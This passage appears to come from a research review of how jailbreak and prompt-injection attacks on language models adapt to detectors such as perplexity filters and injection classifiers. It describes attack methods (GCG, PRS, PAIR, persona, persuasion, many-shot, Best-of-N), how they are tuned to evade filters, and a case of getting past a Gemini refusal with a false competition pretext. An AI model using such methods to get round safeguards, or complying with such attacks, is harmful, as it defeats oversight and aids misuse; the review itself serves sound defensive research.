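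They measure this resemblance with a bigram model, which is a table of how often each token follows each other token. They counted the pairs in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts, code and other text. If $C$ is the number of times something occurs in this collection, the estimated probability of a token given the one before it is

$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}, w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})}.$$

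They add one to the count of every pair, so that a pair missing from the collection gets a tiny probability instead of zero. The perplexity of a window of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs, is then

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}.$$

The window slides along the prompt, and the filter blocks the prompt if any window scores above 38,276. This threshold was chosen so that 99.9% of real text would pass. It is much higher than the threshold of 1,000 that Alon and Kamfonas used because a bigram model predicts each token from only the previous one, so all text scores higher.

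An example shows what the filter tolerates. Suppose ordinary pairs have a probability of 1 in 100 and pairs missing from the collection have a probability of 1 in a billion. With five ordinary pairs and two missing ones,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(100^{5} \cdot (10^{9})^{2}\right)^{1/7} = 10^{28/7} = 10{,}000,$$

and the window passes. With four ordinary pairs and three missing ones, the perplexity is $10^{35/7} = 100{,}000$, and the filter blocks the prompt. It allows an occasional odd pair but not several close together.

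For comparing attacks, counting token pairs has several advantages over scoring whole sentences with a language model. The score is the same whichever model is under attack, and anyone can look up which pairs made a prompt suspicious. The filter needs only a table lookup, and because it isn't a neural network, attackers can't exploit weaknesses specific to neural networks. Using longer sequences of tokens made the filter worse, because most long sequences are rare even in ordinary text.

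The filter would be less practical in a product because it also rejects many requests that aren't in English. When Boreiko and colleagues translated harmful requests into other languages, without adding any attack, it rejected 69% of the Finnish versions, 38% of the French and 26% of the Spanish, but only 0.3% of the English originals.

Boreiko and colleagues then tested five attacks on ten open models, using 300 harmful requests and instructing every model to be safe. They adapted each attack to accept only candidates that passed the filter. GCG, from Zou and colleagues, searches for a suffix. PRS also searches for a suffix, by making random changes, but places it and the request inside a fixed template. The other three attacks produce fluent text by design: Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN, a fast search called BEAST, and PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request. The table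 gives the attacks' average success rates in percent.

| Attack | Fluent by design | Original attack, no filter | Adapted attack, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | No | 89 | 82 |
| GCG | No | 28 | 24 |
| AutoDAN | Yes | 22 | 19 |
| PAIR | Yes | 13 | 13 |
| BEAST | Yes | 10 | 10 |

The filter reduced the success of unadapted GCG and PRS attacks to almost nothing, so a static test would have suggested that the filter eliminated the strongest attacks and left only weak ones. After adaptation, PRS was still by far the strongest attack.

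Attackers facing the filter could therefore keep their existing method and restrict its choices instead of switching to one designed for fluency. The restricted attacks were less conspicuous than the originals but slightly weaker, so in this test the filter did not lead to attacks that would be more dangerous on an undefended model.

Some of PRS's success comes from its template, so its 82% doesn't measure what search alone achieves with fluent text. GCG, which has no template, led AutoDAN by only 5 points under the filter. The claim that search beats attacks designed for fluency therefore depends heavily on how one classifies PRS.

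### How much computation the filter added

Boreiko and colleagues also measured how much computation each attack used, in floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). They tested PRS on Llama 2 with 50 of the harmful requests. With no filter, it succeeded 90% of the time and typically used $3.4 \times 10^{16}$ operations. With the bigram filter, success fell to 62% and the computation rose by half.

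Boreiko and colleagues repeated the test with Jain and colleagues' windowed filter, in which the model scores its own input. The attack again succeeded 62% of the time, but it took nearly seven times as much computation as the unfiltered attack because the attacker had to run the model to check each candidate. Boreiko and colleagues argue that such a filter creates a "false sense of system robustness", because it stops no more attacks than the bigram filter but can lead researchers with limited computation to give up too early. They similarly criticize Jain and colleagues for reporting low success rates even against models with little safety training.

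Evading the model-based filter takes about seven times as much computation as an unfiltered attack, but the total is still small. At $10^{14}$ operations per second, a realistic speed for one data-center chip, the unfiltered attack takes about six minutes and the attack on the model-based filter about forty. The difference would matter to someone who needs a fresh attack for each of thousands of requests, but hardly at all to someone who needs one answer.

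A stricter filter, which passed only 95% of real text instead of 99.9%, helped more. PRS struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama 2. A strict enough fluency requirement can therefore hinder attackers, but the defender then has to handle the 5% of ordinary text that the filter flags.

The drop in attack success also varied by model. Adapting PRS to the filter reduced its success from 82% to 63% on the smaller Llama 2, but only from 97% to 96% on Llama 3.1, a later model. Without any filter, about half of the token pairs in the PRS attacks on Llama 2 were missing from the trillion-token collection, compared with under 4% for Llama 3.1.

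Boreiko and colleagues suggest that Llama 3.1's developers may have trained it on gibberish attacks. If so, safety training had the effect that people expect from filters. It made gibberish less useful, so the search settled on more natural text even though no filter required it. Attackers can then pass a perplexity filter with almost no extra difficulty, because training has already pushed them toward text that passes.

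### Is fluency still expensive?

Later work suggests that much of the gibberish in optimized suffixes was unnecessary. *Mask-GCG* (2025) removed tokens that contributed little, and success rates stayed about the same. An analysis of 600 suffixes found that the shortened ones were more coherent, so the high perplexity was partly a result of the search leaving in unnecessary tokens.

*Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) reports suffixes that take little computation to find, work on many requests and have perplexities that overlap with those of ordinary instructions. A standard perplexity filter misses them, although scoring the suffix separately from the rest of the prompt would catch some. In *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025), the only older method with a fluency term still succeeded 26% of the time against a perplexity filter, while the success rates of three methods without that term fell to zero.

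Jain and colleagues asked whether anyone could build much better text optimizers. The AI agents in *Claudini* have since designed several, but the objective being minimized had no fluency term, so the success rates do not show how well readable attacks would work.

Attackers who use a language model to write their prompts get fluent text without extra effort, but the model's capability limits how well their attacks work. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) tested more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped once the target was more capable than the attacking model.

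Several researchers now follow Boreiko and colleagues in treating computation as the attacker's budget. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) propose a way to evaluate robustness that accounts for computation. In *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026) compare four kinds of attack, including optimization and methods in which a model refines its own prompts, on a common scale of computing operations. They found that the prompt-based methods used computation more efficiently than the optimization-based ones.

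That seems to contradict the earlier finding that PRS outperformed every fluent attack. The difference may depend partly on which attacks represent "optimization", since PRS combines a search with a template. An efficient attack can also have a lower final success rate. Wang and colleagues describe success as a curve that rises with computation and then levels off, and an efficient attack's curve can rise quickly but level off lower.

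Attacks on recent commercial models show the same pattern of early gains. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used TAP, in which a language model refines prompts over several steps. The first step produced 247 of the 477 successes against Fable 5 and 364 of the 670 against Fable 5.1. The most effective attack on Fable 5.1, the newest model in the study, used no refinement and was also the cheapest. Fluent text was the inexpensive option for these attackers, whether or not they had to get past a filter for unnatural inputs.

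### Do readable attacks transfer better?

The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude keep their models' internals secret, so an attacker using a search like GCG has to run it on an open model and hope that the resulting attack transfers, meaning that it also works on the commercial model. If readable attacks transfer better, a filter that pushes attackers toward them could make their attacks more effective even against models without a filter.

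Evidence from 2023 suggests that readable attacks transfer between models better than gibberish does. Zhu and colleagues found that readable suffixes developed on Vicuna succeeded against GPT-3.5 58.9% of the time, compared with 12.8% for gibberish, with no perplexity filter. Liu and colleagues found a similar gap between open models. Gibberish made for Llama 2 worked on Vicuna 13% of the time, while their readable prompts worked 70% of the time.

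They suggest that a search guided closely by one model's internals overfits, exploiting quirks that other models do not share. A prompt that works through its meaning may instead exploit a weakness common to many models. Zhu and colleagues' readable suffixes support this idea. Their search rewarded only agreement and predictability, yet it often produced fictional settings and elaborate formatting demands, which human jailbreakers also use.

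Neither experiment isolates the effect of readability, however. Zhu and colleagues ran all the searches on a single model, which puts gibberish at a disadvantage. Zou and colleagues' 47.4% success rate against GPT-3.5 came from a suffix tuned on several models. The 47.4% and 12.8% figures come from different tests, but much of the gap between them may reflect how many models each search used.

Liu and colleagues started from a human-written prompt that worked on 34% of requests to Vicuna before any optimization, so it accounts for part of the 70% success rate. Their prompts also transferred poorly to Llama 2, which was harder to break. Readable prompts made for Vicuna succeeded only 6.5% of the time on Llama 2, compared with 2.5% for gibberish prompts and 3.5% for the unoptimized human prompt.

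Evidence from prompt injection is similarly ambiguous. In *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025), the success rate of injections made with a GCG-style search fell from 58.6% to 5.55% when the researchers moved them to Llama 3.1. The success rate of the paper's own method fell less, from 71.6% to 44.4%. That method depends less closely on one model's gradients, which could explain the difference even if fluency had no effect.

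Boreiko and colleagues ran a cleaner test by varying the required fluency within a single attack. They generated attacks under bigram filters of different strictness and tried them on several GPT models and large open models. For most targets, transfer remained high whatever the strictness, so making the text more natural did not appear to matter much when the rest of the attack was the same. This favors the view that overfitting harms transfer and that readable attacks often do well because the methods used to find them overfit less.

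### Passing the filter is not the same as looking innocent

A bigram filter checks neighboring tokens, so a string of common pairs can pass even if the whole makes no sense. In Boreiko and colleagues' data, Llama 2 assigns most text a lower perplexity than the bigram model does, but this isn't true of suffixes tuned only against the bigram filter. A language model can still assign such a suffix high perplexity, and a person could also find it strange.

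At the other extreme, Zhu and colleagues' suffixes had an average perplexity of 12, while the median for real user prompts was 126. The comparison is imperfect because the suffix score takes the preceding request into account. A defender could also look for such unusually predictable text, but might flag boilerplate and common phrases too.

Automated attacks do not have to be statistically unusual. Liu and colleagues measured average perplexities of 39 to 54 for their AutoDAN prompts, well within the range of ordinary prose, although Pratap and colleagues group AutoDAN and PAIR with gibberish suffixes as attacks that leave anomalous statistics.

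A filter that looks for harmful content can still catch an attack written in ordinary prose. In both the gibberish and the readable versions of Zhu and colleagues' attack, the harmful request appears in plain words. Azure's filter, which looks for harm in the prompt, let through 90% of the gibberish attacks but only 79.4% of the readable ones. The readable attacks still succeeded more often overall because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were much more likely to comply with the ones that got through. *Logit-Gap Steering* reports a similar limit when the filter checks the model's reply instead of the prompt. Its suffixes had an advantage against perplexity filters, but that advantage disappeared when a filter judged the meaning of the reply.

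## Did detectors cause the turn to persona, persuasion and many-shot attacks?

Both AutoDAN papers give perplexity filters as a reason for their work. Several other well-known attacks from the same period also use ordinary language, so filters might explain them too. If so, the attacks should have appeared after the filters, and their developers should have had filters in mind.

| Date | What appeared | Main reason its developers gave |
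|---|---|---|
| From December 2022 | Role-play prompts shared by ChatGPT users | – |
| July 2023 | Automated search for suffixes | – |
| August–September 2023 | Perplexity filters | Blocking the suffixes |
| October 2023 | PAIR, in which a second model writes the prompt | Saving human effort and queries |
| November 2023 | Automated personas | Saving human effort |
| January 2024 | Automated persuasion | Risks from everyday users |
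| April 2024 | Many-shot prompting | Longer inputs |
| December 2024 | Best-of-N, which scrambles the text | A simple test for text, images and audio |

### Role-play came before the suffixes

Role-play prompts exploit the conflict between refusing and following instructions. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly from users' own labels. The most widespread family, based on DAN, first appeared on Reddit on January 8, 2023. A month later came a second large family, which pretends that ChatGPT has a developer mode. By June 2023, according to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), users of a public website were voting on which jailbreaks worked best. Zou and colleagues didn't publish their suffix search until July 2023,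 so a detector of gibberish cannot have caused these earlier developments.

People did revise their prompts in response to defenses, but those defenses were mostly OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT. DAN had gone through 11 versions by late 2023 as OpenAI blocked old ones and users wrote new ones. Shen and colleagues also found that jailbreaks were longest in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released models with better safeguards. Users may have added text to overcome the safeguards, but three peaks are not much evidence. The new models were also more capable, which could have made longer prompts more useful.

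When Shen and colleagues tested the model released on November 6, 2023, about 71% of the jailbreaks succeeded less than 10% of the time. Yet changing 10% of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. OpenAI had apparently added a safeguard that relied partly on the wording of known prompts. Such wording is also an artifact that a defense can detect, but to avoid this safeguard attackers need only replace some readable words with others.

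### PAIR, personas and persuasion

In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced PAIR, which automates the work of a human jailbreaker, using the kinds of deception that people use on each other. They wanted to avoid the drawbacks of both older approaches. Writing jailbreaks by hand took creativity and labor, while suffix search needed access to a model's internals and a huge number of queries, and its output was hard to interpret. PAIR needed only about 12 queries per success on Vicuna.

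The first version of PAIR mentions filtering only in its conclusion. The researchers knew about defenses against suffixes, because the four people who wrote SmoothLLM, one such defense, also worked on PAIR, and both papers came out in the same month. Researchers benefit from naming a defense that their attack defeats. Since they didn't list evading defenses as a reason for their work, it probably wasn't a major motive.

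PAIR did have an advantage against filters. In a later version of the paper, a perplexity filter cut the suffix attack's success on Vicuna from 56% to 3%, but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%. On GPT-3.5, however, the filter cut PAIR's success from 51% to 17%, so model-written prompts don't always pass. The content of the attacks was also familiar, since PAIR's role-play setting alone found 82 of the 88 successful jailbreaks on Vicuna.

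It is unclear which attack was stronger when no filter was used. The first version of the paper reports a 54% success rate on Llama 2 for suffix search and 10% for PAIR. But two later experiments found rates of 16% and 2% for suffix search on the same model, so the result depends heavily on the set-up.

In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) automated a form of role-play. Their attack gives the model a personality that suits the forbidden task, such as a propagandist for a disinformation request. Models had begun refusing to adopt such personas, and the researchers estimated that getting around this by hand took one to four hours per attack. GPT-4 could write the prompts in seconds, although a person working with it for 10 to 30 minutes got better results.

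The automated prompts raised the share of harmful replies from 0.23% to 42.5% on GPT-4, and the same prompts reached 61% on Claude 2. These figures are probably too low, since the classifier that judged the replies missed about a third of the harmful ones. GPT-3.5 generally failed at writing the attacks, so the method needed a more capable model, and GPT-4 had been available only since March 2023. The paper doesn't cite any work on perplexity filters.

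Persuasion attacks surround a request with arguments that influence people, such as appeals to evidence, authority or emotion. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) argued that safety researchers had concentrated on attacks by experts and neglected the millions of ordinary users who might talk a model into helping. They took 40 persuasion techniques from social science and trained a model to apply them. Some were already in use, and they cite a well-known emotional appeal that a Reddit user had shared.

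Their attacks succeeded on at least 92% of requests to Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 within ten trials. Each trial could go through all 40 techniques, so a single request could involve up to 400 prompts. Two Claude models resisted every persuasive prompt in a comparison that allowed three trials.

Perplexity filters play a larger part in this paper than in the other two. Zeng and colleagues didn't test them because the persuasive prompts read normally, and they criticized existing defenses for often assuming that attacks contain gibberish. They also found that the attack's success rate on Llama 2 stayed at 92% under three kinds of random character edits taken from SmoothLLM. These weaknesses made persuasion more worrying, but they said they studied it because of the risk from ordinary users.

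Later researchers emphasized detectors more. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) introduces its persuasive prompts by noting that perplexity-based defenses can detect unreadable prompts relatively easily. By then, evading such filters had become a standard reason to study fluent attacks.

### Many-shot prompting needed long inputs

Many-shot prompting puts a long series of invented conversations, in which an assistant answers harmful questions, before the real request. It exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its input. With enough examples, the model can follow the pattern and answer the request despite its training to refuse.

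Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) attributes the attack to the growth of context windows, the amount of text a model can process at once. At the start of 2023 a typical window held about 4,000 tokens, and a little over a year later some held a million or more. Anil, Durmus and colleagues call the attack "newly feasible" for this reason in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. On Claude 2.0 it failed with five examples but worked consistently with 256. The longest prompts had almost 70,000 tokens, about 17 times what the earlier windows could hold.

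The mathematics also shows why length mattered. With $n$ examples in the prompt, the results roughly followed

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful reply})\right] = C n^{-\alpha} + K.$$

The left side falls as a harmful reply becomes more likely. $C$ sets how hard the attack is at the start, $\alpha$ sets how quickly more examples help, and $K$ is any limit that remains however many examples the attacker adds. Ordinary safety training changed $C$ but did not reduce $\alpha$. If $\alpha = 0.5$, $K = 0$ and training doubles $C$, the attacker needs four times as many examples for the same chance of success. These fit easily in a context window that has grown more than a hundredfold.

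In 2023, other researchers had already studied versions of the many-shot attack that used only a few examples. Anthropic expected somebody else to discover the long version soon, because long context windows were attracting attention. The attack needs those long windows, which would have made it possible even if nobody had invented perplexity filters.

Many-shot prompting would also be an odd choice for an attacker whose main aim was to look normal, because the prompts are extremely long and repeat the same dialogue format hundreds of times. Anil and colleagues point out that a defender could look for this format, although changing it did not stop the attack and seemed to make it more effective. Anthropic had more success classifying and modifying prompts before they reached the model, which in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

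### Other reasons to write in prose

Most attackers can't see inside a commercial model, so they can write prose instead of running a suffix search on another model and hoping the result transfers. People without technical training would write prose anyway. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) studied 92 people with varied expertise as they created jailbreaks, a task that required no knowledge of optimization.

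Safety training may also have made suffixes less useful. In their comparison, Zeng and colleagues found that suffixes developed on open models succeeded on 86% of requests to GPT-3.5 but none to GPT-4. They suspect that OpenAI added safety measures to its more advanced models after Zou and colleagues published the attack. A filter covering all of OpenAI's models should have stopped the suffixes on GPT-3.5 too, so a change to GPT-4 itself seems more likely. GPT-4 may also have been harder to attack from the start. Either way, attackers would have had a reason to abandon suffixes even if they never encountered a perplexity filter.

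### What people try in practice

Shen and colleagues' collection is a useful record of jailbreaks in 2023 because it includes people who weren't writing papers. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 79% did so only once, which suggests that most were amateurs. The prompts averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary shared prompts. Many were close in meaning to harmless prompts for games and stories, so they are hard to separate by topic.

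Some of these users worried about detection. Members of one Discord group asked each other not to post their prompts publicly, and the prompts took 142 days to reach Reddit. But they were trying to hide their prompts, not to make gibberish more readable. The collection drew on communities devoted to ChatGPT prompts, so it may underrepresent suffixes, but it shows that readable jailbreaks were already abundant.

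*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo and Castro Fernandez, 2025) examined more than 2 million real conversations from general chatbots and jailbreaking communities. Jailbreak attempts were not significantly more complex than normal conversations on several measures, including how probable the text was and how much it could be compressed. Their complexity also remained stable over time, while the models' replies became less toxic, which suggests that safeguards improved.

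Creo and Castro Fernandez take this as evidence against an escalating arms race. It is also evidence against a large shift from gibberish to prose among ordinary users, because their attempts resembled normal text throughout. But changes among a few skilled attackers might not show up in an average, and attackers could express new ideas in equally simple language, which would leave complexity stable.

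*PrompTrend* (2025) found that Discord was the first source of 42.9% of the jailbreaks it tracked. When tested, jailbreaks from Discord succeeded 2.8% of the time, those from Reddit 2.1%, and those from GitHub 1.3%. People keep sharing readable prompts even though few of them work. The survey *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) offers a partial explanation. It found that many people jailbreak chatbots to explore the chatbots' limits or for entertainment, as well as to get information that the chatbots refuse to provide.

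More serious attackers also write their prompts in ordinary language. Google described hackers who posed as security researchers or as students in hacking competitions to get help from its Gemini models. In one case, Gemini refused to identify weaknesses in a compromised system, so the attacker claimed to be taking part in a competition and got useful information. The attacker kept using this pretext for several weeks. The refusal prompted the change, and both requests were in ordinary language. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), an update to Google's findings from November 2025, reports that attackers were increasingly using AI for reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development.

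### Scrambled text still worked

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) showed that obviously unnatural attacks still worked on the leading commercial models. Such attacks should have stopped working if detectors had forced attackers to write naturally. Best-of-N sends many randomly altered versions of a request, with scrambled letters and odd capitalization, until one gets a harmful reply. It requires no access to the model's internals and no writing skill.

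With up to 10,000 tries per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o, 78% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and at least half of those to every other model tested. A hundred tries per request were enough to succeed on 50% of requests to GPT-4o, at a cost of $9. A single unaltered request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded only 0.6% of the time.

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate after $N$ tries approximately followed

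$$-\log(\text{success rate}) = aN^{-b}.$$

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate rose from 41% at 100 tries to 78% at 10,000. A power law through these two points has $b \approx 0.28$, so each tenfold increase in tries cuts $-\log(\text{success rate})$ by almost half. The curve gives a success rate of about 62% at 1,000 tries. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the relationship is a clean power law, but does not dispute that more tries help.

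The altered prompts are less reliable than the best suffixes. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it produced a harmful reply only about 20% of the time. The attack works by varying the input until an unlikely failure happens.

*LIAR* (2024) argues that people can readily spot such corrupted prompts and that a perplexity filter can easily stop them. This is plausible, since typos raise perplexity sharply. If so, the commercial services in these tests probably weren't enforcing a strict perplexity filter, more than a year after researchers had proposed one. Hughes and colleagues switched off Gemini's optional safety filter, though, and companies may screen their consumer chatbots differently. But if attackers never encountered a perplexity filter, it can't have pushed them toward fluent text.

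Adding many-shot prompting to Best-of-N reduced the tries needed for a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about 6,000 to 274. These prompts would be both scrambled and extremely long, so an attacker trying to avoid detection would not choose them.

Fluent attacks became more common in research, but researchers also kept developing other unnatural attacks. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) lists 32 jailbreak papers, including one from February 2024 on an attack that uses ASCII art and one from October 2024 on an attack that flips characters. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) still includes 19 cipher-based jailbreaks in its tests of recent models.

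### Displacement, innovation or neither

Attackers are likely to shift toward role-play wherever a strict filter blocks suffixes. But none of the field studies follows attackers on a service before and after it installs a filter, so they don't show how often this has happened.

PAIR and automated personas changed how attackers produce prompts, but the underlying deceptions were old. Their developers mainly wanted to save labor and queries, and capable models made this possible. Automated persuasion was somewhat more innovative because it applied a systematic set of techniques from social science. Filters made its fluency more valuable and probably encouraged later work, but the first researchers had enough reason to develop it even without filters.

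Many-shot prompting was unrelated to perplexity filters, and Best-of-N moved away from the fluent inputs that filters would favor. The AutoDAN attacks are therefore the clearest innovations that detectors helped to cause, though their developers also had other motives.

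## What happens when attackers adapt to one particular detector?

Researchers faced this question with image classifiers, programs that label pictures, years before anyone searched for jailbreak suffixes. An attacker could make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Nobody had found a reliable way to make classifiers label these adversarial images correctly, so several groups tried to detect and reject them instead.

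### Ten detectors of adversarial images

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten of these detectors. Six were much less effective than their developers believed, even against an attack that wasn't designed to evade them. When Carlini and Wagner tailored an attack to each detector, five provided no protection, three provided a little, and two helped only on simple images.

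Attackers originally searched for the smallest change to a picture that would produce a wrong label. To tailor the attack to a detector, they mostly changed the search's objective so that the detector also had to accept the result. One detector caught 98.5% of adversarial images of handwritten digits when the attacker ignored it. The tailored attack evaded it every time, with pixel changes only 10% larger on average.

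Another detector separated natural digits from adversarial ones by their fine statistical patterns. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border pixels. Each digit is centered in a blank frame, so these pixels are nearly always zero in natural images, but the attack had changed them. Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. Even with the digits, an attacker could evade the detector by leaving the border unchanged.

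One detector used the classifier to measure how typical an image was, much as perplexity uses a language model to measure how typical a text is. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial image scored as more typical than the original 80% of the time. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues' readable suffixes had lower perplexity than most real prompts.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that adversarial images had "no known intrinsic properties" that set them apart from regular ones. The traces that detectors had picked up were artifacts of particular attack methods or image datasets.

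Removing the traces sometimes made the attacks more conspicuous. On the handwritten digits, evading either of two detectors required almost twice as much change to the image, which was enough for people to start noticing.

The most effective detector ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flagged images that got inconsistent labels. It still caught 60% of adversarial images from the first attack tailored to it. Carlini and Wagner then gave the attack a better objective, and it succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attack, the detector would have looked fairly robust.

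### Why a strong detector implies a strong classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting an adversarial image and labeling it correctly are closely linked, even though detection seems easier.

Let $d$ measure the distance between two pictures. A detector is robust at distance $\epsilon$ on a picture $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every picture within $\epsilon$ of $x$.

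We can use this detector to build a classifier that never rejects anything. An attacker changes $x$ into $\hat{x}$, which is at most $\epsilon/2$ away. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, the classifier uses the detector's label. Otherwise it searches all pictures within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, $x'$, and uses that label. The search always finds something, because $x$ itself is within range and the detector accepts it. The label is also correct, because

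$$d(x, x') \leq d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \leq \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon,$$

and within $\epsilon$ of $x$ the detector accepts only pictures that it labels correctly. The classifier is therefore robust at distance $\epsilon/2$, although the search could take impossibly long.

This can be used to check whether a detector's reported results are plausible. One paper claimed that its detector of altered CIFAR-10 images had 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached only 30%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the results for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. None of the papers had claimed to have such a classifier, and most had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks.

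The proof does not rule out such a slow classifier. But a shortage of data seemed to be what made robust classifiers hard to build, and Tramèr's construction uses no more data than the detector did. So it was more likely that the tests in the 12 papers were weak than that all 12 contained an accidental breakthrough.

The argument does not carry over directly to jailbreaks, because it requires a distance measure under which going from one picture to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. Tramèr points out that the usual measure for adversarial patches, which cover part of a picture, does not meet this requirement.

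A jailbreaker can write anything and does not have to stay close to an original text, even though text has true distances, such as the number of edits needed to turn one string into another. Changing one word can also turn a harmless request into a harmful one, so neighboring texts may require different decisions. A jailbreak detector could therefore work well without implying a breakthrough elsewhere, but attacking it is the only way to find out whether it does.

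Jain and colleagues added a perplexity penalty to the search for suffixes. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes a more general version of this attack, which penalizes whatever a particular detector measures and can reduce that detector's catch rate to almost zero.

### Attacking 12 language-model defenses

Nasr and colleagues carried out the broadest test of this kind in October 2025. Their 12 defenses included extra instructions to the model, training on known attacks, separate detectors, and checks that depend on a secret. They used four kinds of attacker:

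- a gradient-based search like Zou and colleagues' method
- a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for attacks that came closer to succeeding
- an evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising attacks
- more than 500 people, who competed for $20,000 in prizes

For each defense, the researchers chose the attackers they thought most likely to succeed, and they did not try to limit computation. They left out designs that set an agent's plan before the agent reads untrusted material, because most of the attacks were bound to fail against them.

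Defenses that did very well against fixed attacks did badly against adaptive ones. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defenses that use extra instructions, while the evolutionary search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Another defense, which trains a model against jailbreaks, failed on every request.

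Four of the defenses were detectors. Three were small classifiers trained on a mix of harmless prompts and known attacks, and the fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. Nasr and colleagues tested them on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent reads material that may contain injections. The table gives the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The last column leaves out scenarios in which the search never succeeded.

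| Detector | User tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Median tries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard held up best, but with it the agent completed only about half as many of its users' tasks as it did without a detector. PromptGuard had little effect on either the agent's work or the attacks. Part of PIGuard's advantage may therefore come from flagging more inputs overall. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would still offer even modest protection if they were tuned to an acceptable false positive rate.

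The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of detector. Without a detector, the search succeeded 75% of the time against GPT-5 Mini. The success rate fell to 49% with PIGuard but was 81% with Protect AI.

The detectors did make attacks take more tries. With PIGuard, the median rose from 13 to 46, and the real increase was larger because the median omits failures. A few dozen tries would not discourage a serious attacker, though the search used the detector's confidence score after each try, which a real attacker might not be able to see.

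In the 29 scenarios that both people and the evolutionary search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% within 800 tries, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. But this compares many people with a single run of the search. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. In image research, by contrast, simple algorithms had broken defenses far better than people could. With language, people can contribute ideas that automated searches miss, and the attacks they write are usually readable from the start.

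### Did the detectors change the attacks?

Many of the inputs that got past the detectors resembled routine workplace notes or procedures, and often did not clearly try to override the user's request. Nasr and colleagues argue that a detector could not flag such text out of context without also flagging a lot of ordinary text.

Detectors seem to select for inconspicuous attacks, but the evidence is incomplete. The published examples show one successful input for each combination of model and defense. For Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defense, the example is an order openly marked as important. With a detector, the examples mostly resemble notes or company procedures. But the example for GPT-5 Mini with no defense also resembles a routine note, so a model's own resistance can favor the same style. Nobody counted how often each style succeeded with and without a detector.

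For defenses based on extra instructions, Nasr and colleagues compared the successful attacks in general terms and "did not observe any measurable difference" in their types. This makes sense because extra instructions do not filter out any style of writing, so attackers have no style to avoid. The result also shows that a defense can fail against adaptive attackers without changing what their attacks look like.

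The study's automated search tried encodings, other languages, unusual formats and disguises, but the researchers did not notice any completely new strategy. The search mostly found versions of old strategies that happened to get past the detector.

In the human competition, 9.3% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% succeeded with it. These percentages don't show that PromptGuard made anyone's attacks better, because they partly measure persistence. Participants did not know which defenses they might be facing, and they could spend as much effort as they liked on each challenge. A prize for the shortest successful prompt also encouraged people who had already succeeded to submit again.

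### Checks that depend on a secret

Some defenses detect injections by their effect on a model instead of their wording. *DataSentinel* (2025) gives a detection model some untrusted text, along with an instruction to repeat a random secret key and ignore the text. If the model repeats the key, the system treats the text as clean. Otherwise, it assumes an injected instruction interfered.

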